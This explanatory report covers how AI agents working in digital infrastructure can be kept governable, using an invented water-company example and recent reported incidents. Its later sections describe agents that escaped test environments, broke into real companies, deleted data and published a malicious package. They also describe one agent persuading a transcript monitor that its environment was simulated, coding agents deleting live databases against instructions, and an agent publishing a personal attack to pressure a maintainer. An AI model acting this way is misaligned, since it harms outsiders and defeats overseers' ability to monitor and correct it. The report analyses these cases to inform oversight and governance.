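# Keeping AI agents in digital infrastructure governable over time

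## What is an AI agent inside digital infrastructure, and when is it governable?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside it. For example, an agent working through a backlog of invoices can open each one, compare it with the order, write to the supplier about a discrepancy and send the payment. Digital infrastructure is the shared layer of computing, network, identity, payment and data systems on which other services depend, such as cloud platforms and bank transfer systems. Agents now work inside that layer, often without a person approving each step. In a statement reported by CDO Magazine, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and buy goods.

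An agent is governable when authorised people can see it, attribute its actions, direct it, stop it, correct it and answer for it. Arguments about what an organisation must have in place before it deploys an agent depend on the definitions of "agent" and "governable", and both are contested.

Researchers have never settled on one meaning of "agent". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel identified four properties that come in degrees: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (power to affect the surroundings), goal complexity and generality. In law, by contrast, an agent is someone whose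 acts can bind whoever appointed them. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and produces more. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the other components. Instructions set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language. Memory stores information from earlier work. Tools let the agent write to a database, control a device or make a payment.

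Ordinary software runs these parts in a loop. It sends the model the task, the instructions and a record of everything so far. The model produces a next step, usually a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished, when the loop reaches a preset limit or when a person stops it.

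So the model never accesses the bank account directly. It produces a request, and separate software carries it out using a credential (a digital key that lets the agent use a system). An organisation can check the request before the software acts on it. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) criticises several popular toolkits for building groups of agents because their limits are only sentences in the prompt, such as telling a model that it is a careful reviewer, and nothing outside the model blocks a destructive request. A payment limit enforced by the bank still holds if the model ignores the limit in its prompt.

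The loop also separates an agent from a fixed script. An engineer who writes a script to pay all approved invoices at six o'clock can list in advance everything it will do. An agent's model picks each step during the run, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths. If an invoice does not match its order, the script rejects it, while the agent might look up the delivery note, email the supplier, or pay for the part of the order that arrived. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that vendors also use the word "agent" for products that follow predefined steps, so the label does not reliably show whether a product is an agent in this sense.

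A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but the chatbot's output goes to a person, who can ignore it. An agent can act directly, so it may have already made a wrong payment before anyone notices the mistake.

The distinction between an agent product and its running copies matters for control. One product can run as many copies at once, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls each copy an agent instance. Each has its own user, history, memory and set of tools, so two copies of the same product can behave quite differently. One may have permission to move money while another can only read files. Because some copies exist for a single task, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that if a person has to register every copy before it starts, staff will either skip the step or run their agents somewhere that does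 not require it.

The same paper separates a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, from the authority a deployment gives it. Even a perfectly aligned agent therefore needs limits on what it may do. IMDA also separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides when and how to act). An agent that plans all its own work but can only read a database has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that can send large payments, but only through a fixed procedure with a manager's approval, has little autonomy and a large action-space. Narrowing either one reduces the harm an agent can do unattended, and permissions are usually easier to verify than autonomy.

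### A water company's agent

In an invented example, a regional water company buys an agent from a software firm, which built it on an AI laboratory's model. The agent checks invoices, orders parts for pumps and treatment works, pays suppliers and changes settings on the cloud service that hosts the company's billing and maintenance systems. It takes about 10,000 actions a day, or one every nine seconds. Most are trivial, such as reading a delivery note or updating a row in a table, but a few are not.

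The company already uses agents more widely than official advice recommends. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, so many other deployments presumably go beyond the advice too.

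Several parties are involved with the agent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, here the water company. Developers build the model or the agent; here they are the laboratory and the software firm. The deployer puts the agent into use and sets its task and permissions. Here the water company is also the deployer, but the deployer and principal can be different parties. If a bank offers its customers a shopping agent, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a principal. Users, in Tang and Saadé's terms, interact with the system without controlling its configuration; at the water company they are the finance clerks and maintenance planners. The host platform is the cloud provider on whose machines the agent runs.

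Authority reaches the agent through a delegation chain, in which a person passes authority to an agent, which may pass it on to other agents or tools. The company's board authorises the finance director to spend. She approves a policy that lets the agent pay invoices below £5,000. A systems administrator implements the policy by giving the agent credentials for the bank and the cloud service. A running copy of the agent picks up a batch of invoices, finds a delivery note missing and starts a second copy to look for it. The second copy queries a supplier's ordering system, where another company's agent may answer.

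Limits can be lost at every handover. The £5,000 limit may be in the director's policy and the agent's instructions but not in the bank credential, which would let the agent spend more than anyone intended. The second copy may inherit the first copy's power to pay, even though it only needed to read a delivery note.

### How an agent becomes embedded

An agent is embedded when other work depends on it, so removing it would break something. An agent can become embedded by operating a system. The water company's agent adjusts cloud settings, and agents elsewhere release new versions of software. After some months, the agent has made most of the system's settings, and the staff who once configured it by hand may not know the reasons for them. A badly chosen goal can do damage here without any outside attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent tasked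 with maximising uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart.

An agent can also become embedded by acting across services that belong to other people, such as by buying goods, making payments or filing a tax return. Its actions then affect the records of firms that never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know they are doing so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is acting. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers on home or local connections.

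People and other agents can also come to rely on an agent's output without anybody deciding that they should. Suppose the water company's maintenance planners start to use the agent's stock figures to schedule repairs, and a second agent starts to use the repair schedule to book contractors. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent makes up an inventory figure and the agents downstream order far too much stock or too little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a more serious scenario, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker who breaks into one minor tool in its workflow gains all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

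Reliance is probably the hardest of the three to manage, because a planner who copies a number into a spreadsheet leaves no trace that an administrator can look up. Operating a system requires a permission and buying requires an account, and both leave such a trace.

### What "governable" requires, and of whom

Official and technical definitions of "governable" tend to be narrower than the one given above. The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles call for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, defines governability as the degree to which people or monitoring software can detect a model's errors before it commits to an output, and correct them once detected. *Beyond Autonomy* describes a "governability gap" when a system lacks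 mechanisms to prevent, detect and recover from misbehaviour, even if its model is well aligned.

These definitions are useful because an engineer can test for them. But an agent could pass all three tests while nobody knew on whose authority it had acted or who owed compensation for any damage. For Tang and Saadé, the core failure is that agents become unaccountable, acting without clear lines of oversight, attribution or recourse. That is why there are six parts, each of which comes in degrees.

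| Part | What someone must be able to do | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | Tell that an agent is acting, and follow what it does | Finance staff can open its activity log; a supplier may take its orders for a person's |
| Attributed | Trace an action to a running copy and to whoever authorised it | The bank recognises the company's credential but not the copy that used it |
| Directed | Set and change its task and limits | The company controls instructions and permissions; only the laboratory can change the model |
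| Stopped | Halt it, and any copies it started, in time to matter | The cloud provider can cut it off at once; payments already at the bank go through |
| Corrected | Repair both the effect and its cause | The company can restore an old cloud setting; it needs the supplier's help to recover money |
| Answered for | Explain the harm and make it good | The company faces its customers, then perhaps turns to the software firm |

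As the last column suggests, whether an agent is governable depends on who is trying to govern it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is meaningful only when reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. In a deployment like this one, these are split among different people. For example, a clerk may recognise a wrong payment but be unable to halt the agent, while the cloud provider can halt it but does not know which payments are wrong.

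Staufer and colleagues found the same split in commercial products that let businesses assemble their own agents. The platform cannot foresee every use its customers will make of an agent, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Of the 30 products studied, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously had none documented. Some business platforms only allowed stopping every agent at once. The researchers read documents and did not test the products, so some may have stop controls that are not documented, but an undocumented control is of little use to a deployer choosing a product.

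Outsiders have less control over the agent. A regulator can normally demand records and explanations, but mostly after the event. A household that loses its water because the agent failed to order a pump seal cannot see, direct or stop the agent. It can only hope that somebody answers for the failure, which depends on other people having attributed the failure to someone. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding for this purpose, which means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for instance for a lawsuit.

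The interests of these parties also conflict, because giving the developer more control can leave the deployer with less. If the laboratory can replace the model remotely, it can correct a dangerous fault for every customer overnight, but it can also change how the water company's agent behaves without the company's consent.

### Accurate agents, reliable agents and governable agents

A better agent would still need most of this, because accuracy does not guarantee even reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability through consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure and the severity of the harm failures cause. To score consistency, they run an agent on the same task many times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds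 on half its attempts at each task scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, despite having zero accuracy, because its results are perfectly consistent. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may do better, but accuracy and reliability would still need to be measured separately.

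*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists governability separately from consistency and safety, as something to evaluate in any system that acts on its surroundings or retains memory. Suppose the water company's agent pays the right supplier the right amount 9,999 times in 10,000, but uses a password that it shares with four other programs and keeps no record of its steps. The agent is highly accurate but close to ungovernable, because when a payment goes wrong, nobody can establish which program sent it, and cancelling the password stops all five programs.

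A less accurate agent might misread one invoice in twenty, but have its own credential and hold every payment for a day, during which a named manager can cancel it. This agent is unreliable but fairly governable, and a sensible finance director might well prefer it for payments. If an agent were changing a cloud setting that takes effect within a second, nobody would have time to cancel the change, so she would want reliability as well.

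Ruddell reports some experimental support for treating accuracy and governability separately. In his tests, a model's accuracy on benchmarks did not predict whether a detectable signal came before its errors. Two of the three instruction-following models he could assess for this gave wrong answers with no such signal. This evidence is thin because his six models were small and old, the largest having 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and he works for a company in the AI safety business. The shared password is a stronger reason to separate the two properties, because no improvement in the model would fix it.

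A good result at launch also doesn't guarantee that an agent will remain governable. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an agent's memory and skills may change after a person has delegated a task to it, so that person also takes a risk on what the agent will become. An agent that has changed in this way, or that an attacker has compromised, cannot be the only thing enforcing its own limits. The water company needs at least some controls that the agent cannot alter, such as the bank's payment limit, and that requires the bank's cooperation.

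## Why should oversight, responsibility, auditability and coordination come before deployment?

The water company cannot fully control its agent without help from its bank, and many policy researchers think most organisations that deploy agents are in a similar position. They conclude that four conditions should hold before an agent starts work. People must be able to watch the agent and intervene in time (oversight). The parties must have settled who is responsible for what. Someone independent must be able to check from records what the agent did and by whose authority (auditability). Governments and companies must also coordinate. Tang and Saadé call these conditions "prerequisites for trustworthy deployment" in a white paper published in April 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

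### The argument in the white paper

Tang and Saadé do not set out their argument as a list of premises, but it comes to roughly this:

1. An agent acts on authority that someone delegated to it earlier, and it works across several systems, sometimes for hours.
2. As a result, what a person intended, who acted and which transaction took place no longer line up, although existing controls assume that they do.
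3. Several parties each control part of the agent, including the model's developer, the host platform, the deployer and the suppliers of its tools.
4. So no single party can see everything the agent does or correct everything that goes wrong.
5. A deployment is trustworthy only if people can see what the agent does, check it, correct it and answer for it.
6. Trustworthy deployment therefore requires oversight, settled responsibility, auditable records and coordination between the parties.

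When a maintenance planner orders a pump seal from a website, her click shows what she wants, her login shows who she is, and the order has a clear beginning and end. When the agent orders one, the intention is in a policy that the finance director approved months ago, the login belongs to the company, and the order may be one of forty steps in a repair job. A check for stolen passwords will find nothing wrong, because the credential is genuine.

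The claim that no single party can see or correct the whole is true only to a degree. A bank that runs its own model on its own machines and limits the agent to its own systems could see and correct nearly everything, so it would need little coordination. The claim about what makes a deployment trustworthy is a value judgement that Tang and Saadé mostly assume.

The white paper gives two reasons to establish oversight, responsibility, auditability and coordination before deployment. If the parties settle responsibility only after harm occurs, victims may have no clear way to get compensation and companies cannot price the risk. Early design choices also tend to become defaults that are hard to change.

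Tang and Saadé drew on a literature review and on interviews, closed workshops and roundtables held between 2024 and early 2026. Most of the meetings were held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell how many participants held a given view or who employed them. Their material is decent evidence of what worries practitioners but weak evidence that the four conditions work.

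Microsoft, which sells agent software, funded the research, and Saadé manages an AI security product at Cisco. The institute says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Some of the recommendations would probably increase demand for security products. Microsoft could lose money from another recommendation, which is to decide in advance whether developers or deployers pay for harm, even when it is unintended.

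### Why changing the model is not enough

Much safety research tries to change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues accept that this helps but argue that it leaves gaps. Developers struggle to make models resist manipulation, so companies may want further assurance before relying on them. Criminals have no reason to choose safer models. And the water company cannot retrain the supplier's agent that answers its queries, however well its own agent behaves.

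Chan and colleagues therefore propose agent infrastructure, meaning systems and shared protocols outside agents that attribute, shape and correct what they do. They compare it to road safety. Driver training improves drivers, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the conditions in which everyone drives. Agent infrastructure would have three functions:

- **Attribution** links an action to a particular agent and to the people behind it. The water company's bank could then tell which running copy had sent a payment.
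- **Interaction** shapes how agents deal with others, for instance through a separate channel for agent traffic, or a layer that holds an action until a person approves it.
- **Response** detects harm and repairs it, through incident reports and rollback (undoing an agent's actions).

Infrastructure can also reinforce work on models. Browsers warn people about websites that lack a secure connection, and a certification system could similarly warn agents away from other agents that lack safeguards.

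The road analogy does not hold for adoption. A road authority can install a traffic light on its own, and every driver will meet it, but an identity scheme for agents achieves little until banks, shops and platforms recognise it. Governments may therefore have to encourage adoption. Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollback are easier to start with because they help even if few others adopt them. Much of what they catalogue is still only proposed, so the case that model training leaves gaps is stronger than the case that these systems would fill them.

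### How the four conditions depend on one another

Suppose the water company's agent pays £4,800 into a fraudster's account after receiving new bank details in a message that appears to come from a supplier's agent. The water company's records show the message and the payment, and the bank's records show a valid credential. Only the supplier's records can show whether its agent sent the message or someone forged it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an investigation may need logs that another party controls. If the supplier refuses to share them, the water company may be entitled to compensation but unable to prove it.

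Liability cannot be enforced unless harm can be attributed to whoever caused it. Attribution depends on records, and getting another company's records usually requires an agreement made before the harm occurred. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalising the wrong AI agent does not deter the one that caused the harm. Penalising agents directly is speculative, but the same logic applies to fining companies.

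Even within a single organisation, it can be hard to trace an error to its cause. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment approval system in which one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third executes. When a payment turns out to be wrong, the fragmented logs make it hard to determine which agent or design choice was responsible.

Responsibility also supports the other conditions, because a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to fund monitoring and keep good logs. By contrast, Chan and colleagues warn that developers and users have less reason to supervise their agents if rollback is easy and somebody else bears its cost. They suggest insurance terms as a remedy, such as making users pay part of each loss.

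The four conditions can be met at different times, though. The water company could set up approval rules and its own logs this month without waiting for a government or a supplier.

### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Calling oversight, responsibility, auditability and coordination prerequisites could mean that a deployment without them will fail, that it is wrong, or that nobody is justified in trusting it. Organisations already deploy agents widely, but this is evidence only against the claim that such deployments will fail.

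*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Controls have not kept up. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own. A survey of senior AI executives by EY (2026), which sells advice on AI controls, also found deployment outpacing oversight. These surveys record opinions, but they suggest that organisations can deploy agents without good controls.

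Poor controls may at least limit how much authority companies give their agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. A change over a single month could reflect a different mix of respondents, but it fits a pattern of companies keeping their agents while narrowing what they may do.

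Controls also have drawbacks. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 75% of 1,667 executives said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.

The moral claim is different, because a common practice can still be wrong. The claim is most plausible where the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, such as a household that loses its water. It is much less plausible for an agent that only drafts internal summaries, since the company bears most of the loss. If an agent would catch pump faults that overworked staff miss, delaying it to perfect its documentation also harms households.

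The claim about trust is the most defensible. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. Assessing the risk requires records, and bounding it requires limits and the ability to intervene. If the water company's agent runs for two years without a known mistake, but nobody has ever checked for duplicate payments, the company is relying on the agent without good grounds for trusting it. The claim about trust also fits the white paper's wording best, since Tang and Saadé write of "trustworthy" deployment. It does not require all four conditions in full for every agent, because an agent that stays inside a single company's systems needs little outside coordination.

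### Should reliable models come first?

Some people would put the effort into improving the models rather than overseeing them. Airline passengers, for example, rely on a certification process instead of supervising flight software themselves, and the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could similarly require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into live use.

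Greater reliability would also leave fewer errors for human reviewers to catch, a task they do badly. If the water company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and makes one error in 10,000, reviewers have to find about one error among each day's actions. At one error in a million, there would be about one every 100 days.

But the company would have to know that the error rate was that low. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* comparable trials produce no errors, one can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million error-free actions, or 300 days of the agent's work. During that time the developer could not change the model, and somebody would have to check the actions for errors, so putting reliability first depends on auditability.

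Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient, and they did not test deliberate attacks. In their customer-service tests, the newest models broke rules less often, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that deployers keep measuring reliability.

A reliable agent can also consistently pursue the wrong thing. DeBardeleben points out that the OpenAI agent that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was still pursuing its assigned objective. With more reliable models, agents would need less oversight, perhaps much less, but reliability would not establish who authorised an agent or who is liable when it fails.

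### Can organisations learn by deploying?

Another view is that organisations should deploy agents, see what goes wrong and fix it. Nobody can foresee every way an agent will fail in a particular company, and rules written too early may guard against the wrong failures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that existing security evaluations only partly capture real conditions. AI coding assistants seem to support this view, because they spread widely despite imperfect reliability.

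Rabanser and colleagues attribute that success to human review, since a programmer approves the assistant's output before it takes effect. Organisations that used coding assistants therefore already had oversight in place while they learned. An organisation cannot learn from a mistake it never notices or cannot trace, and it may notice some mistakes too late to reverse them.

Shared infrastructure can be especially hard to fix later. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to tell one another where to send traffic. Any network can claim to have a route, and the protocol has no way to verify the claim. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version. A network may benefit from switching only once enough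 others have switched, and a bad protocol for agents could persist for the same reason.

A moderate version of this view avoids most of these problems. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* recommends expanding safeguards as an agent is allowed to do more. The water company could begin with an agent that only drafts payments, then let it send small ones, and then raise the limit if the records justify it. From the first day, the company would need logs and a way to stop the agent, but it could add agreements with suppliers later, before the agent starts dealing with them. Tang and Saadé could accept most of this, since they want people to be able to revise or revoke an agent's authorisation as they observe its behaviour.

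### Are existing law and commercial incentives enough?

Courts and regulators hold people and organisations, not the machines, accountable for autopilots and medical devices. There is no obvious reason to treat agents differently. Tang and Saadé themselves cite a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in which the US Federal Trade Commission signalled that large companies cannot escape responsibility by blaming a vendor's technology. Customers also have reason to prefer agents they can supervise, which gives vendors a reason to build the controls.

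The legal half of this view is partly right. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* acknowledges that regulation exists, but argues that it assigns duties to particular roles and sectors, which do not neatly match an agent's whole workflow. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for dividing duties between a "provider" and a "deployer", when an agent's behaviour comes from the combination of a model, the software around it and its permissions. That criticism seems overstated, because a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model can count as a provider under the Act.

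*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on UK regulation, identifies a possible accountability loophole and suggests closing it by extending existing law or regulators' powers. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that agents could obey every existing law and still cause harm through their speed and scale, though it notes the counterargument that such concerns are not new. These papers suggest that existing law needs amending more than replacing, although scholars such as Noam Kolt are still working out how to divide liability.

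The case for relying on commercial incentives is weaker. Chan and colleagues note that major social media companies have not given users finer control over their feeds, such as a way to see less sensational content, and that some of these controls could reduce advertising revenue. An AI company that earns money from its agents' purchases might also hesitate to let users restrict them. A household that depends on the water company is not even a customer of the firm that built the agent.

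DeBardeleben adds that liability affects an agent only through the controls a company installs beforehand. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade the water company to set a payment limit, which then stops the payment.

### Are agents just more infrastructure?

The most modest alternative is to manage agents like any other critical system, without new concepts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend handling AI security within established cyber security frameworks, because agents are software running on ordinary machines and networks. Security teams already know how to restrict permissions, verify identities, monitor systems and respond to incidents. DeBardeleben largely agrees. He wants narrow permissions, boring logs and reversible changes, and he admits there is force in the objection that he is only renaming ordinary operations safety.

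This view differs from Tang and Saadé's mainly in vocabulary. The agencies reject a separate discipline, but they also describe governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites". They add that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. In one of their examples, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. An employee who has no authority over the firewall asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the employee's do not.

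An ordinary activity log might record only that a trusted account did something within its permissions. To catch the problem, the company would have to check and record both the employee's authority and the agent's. Tracing authority along a delegation chain is probably the most useful addition in the newer literature. A water company that already manages its passwords, backups and contractors well would have much of the rest in place.

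## What has happened where agents already act on live systems?

The public evidence about agents on live systems consists of reported incidents, a few experiments and surveys of what developers publish. The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during security tests at AI companies, when agents broke into real organisations. The AI companies usually found out weeks or months later.

### Security tests that reached real companies

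Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model receives a fictional target and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta used exercises run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Some of Irregular's test environments had unintended internet access, although Anthropic had told its models in the instructions that they had none.

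Anthropic started looking for problems only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August, while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

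Meta confirmed a similar intrusion on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed three intrusions on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal uncovered them, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

| Model | What it reached | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Systems belonging to outside organisations, in January | Anthropic, in August |
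| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target; the model copied user data and deleted records | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository, where it published a malicious package; 15 systems that installed the package; a security firm's database | The repository's automated checks removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic discovered the incident on 24 July |
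| An internal Anthropic research model | One company's online application | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies' systems, in May | Irregular told the AI companies in late July |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | One company's systems, which it reportedly altered | Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August |

The immediate repairs were fairly simple. Irregular fixed its test environments, and Anthropic and Google contacted the affected companies. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring and set security requirements for outside testers.

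The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs that attacked the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but no run stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but it treated the internet as simulated in its later reasoning. The research model stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. But it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript, so the stop may have been luck.

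Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it mainly blamed the test set-up, because the models' reasoning described a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, since they explained away evidence and pursued the task recklessly. In one experiment, its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous.

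In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time.

Companies do not normally tell their agents to attack anything, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the tendency to cross boundaries also appears outside hacking exercises. On simulated software and data engineering tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Deployers therefore need test results for the exact version they run.

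### Which conditions were missing from the tests

Oversight was the clearest gap. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the company acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, made the same criticism of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with Osmonbekov for *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026).

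More monitoring alone might not have been enough. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

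Auditability was better, at least for Anthropic. It had kept transcripts, so it could reconstruct a run from months earlier, and it has given METR wide access to those transcripts. The organisations that the models broke into had no such records, and those that had not noticed the break-in depended entirely on Anthropic to tell them.

Responsibility for containment was unclear. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. Coordination was also weak. A fault at a single supplier affected tests at four competing companies. This is a small example of systemic risk, the risk that one fault spreads through many connected organisations. The water company would face a similar problem if its software firm made the same mistake for every customer.

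Some agents have acted on outside systems after testers deliberately gave them internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran such tests from 25 to 28 July 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog tracks these incidents, quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and an outsider publicly warned that the code was malware. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

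An agent can also misuse a public service without breaking into anything. One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department in October, and the department had not processed any of them (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic's tests also led to a fabricated homicide report being sent to authorities in Philadelphia, and the company has revised its evaluation process (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*). A stronger password would not have prevented the visa applications, because the form is open to everyone. The department would have needed a way to tell that an agent was applying, and on whose behalf.

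### Damage in ordinary business use

Agents have also caused damage in ordinary work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his public account, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. That instruction was only a sentence in a prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced it. According to the agent's messages, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the rollback function and it worked. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

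In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of a live cloud system, as the Financial Times reported the following February. The interruption lasted about 13 hours and affected a tool that customers in one region of China used to track their cloud spending. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it later required a second person to review access to live systems. Amazon's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but oversight was also missing, because the agent could use all of them without a second person's approval.

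An agent can also cause harm through someone who follows its advice. At Meta, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted a reply itself, and its advice was wrong. An employee relied on the reply, and employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, according to Bonifield in The Verge. A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data. The agent did not need access to the data, because the employee who relied on its reply had enough. A rule that a person must approve posts would have let the engineer block the reply, but the engineer might not have recognised that the advice was wrong.

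In these three cases, the agent harmed the organisation or person using it, and the damage came to light within hours or days. The security tests harmed outsiders, and the AI companies took much longer to find out. One likely reason is that a deployer notices when its own database disappears, but has to look for damage to somebody else's. If the water company's agent sent hundreds of mistaken orders to a small supplier, the supplier would probably notice first.

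Outsiders may also struggle to find out who is responsible for an agent. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes an agent called MJ Rathbun, which offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. An account name does not reveal who runs an agent, so the target of such an attack may have nobody to complain to. This case lacked both settled responsibility and the identity binding to support it.

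### An experiment with six agents

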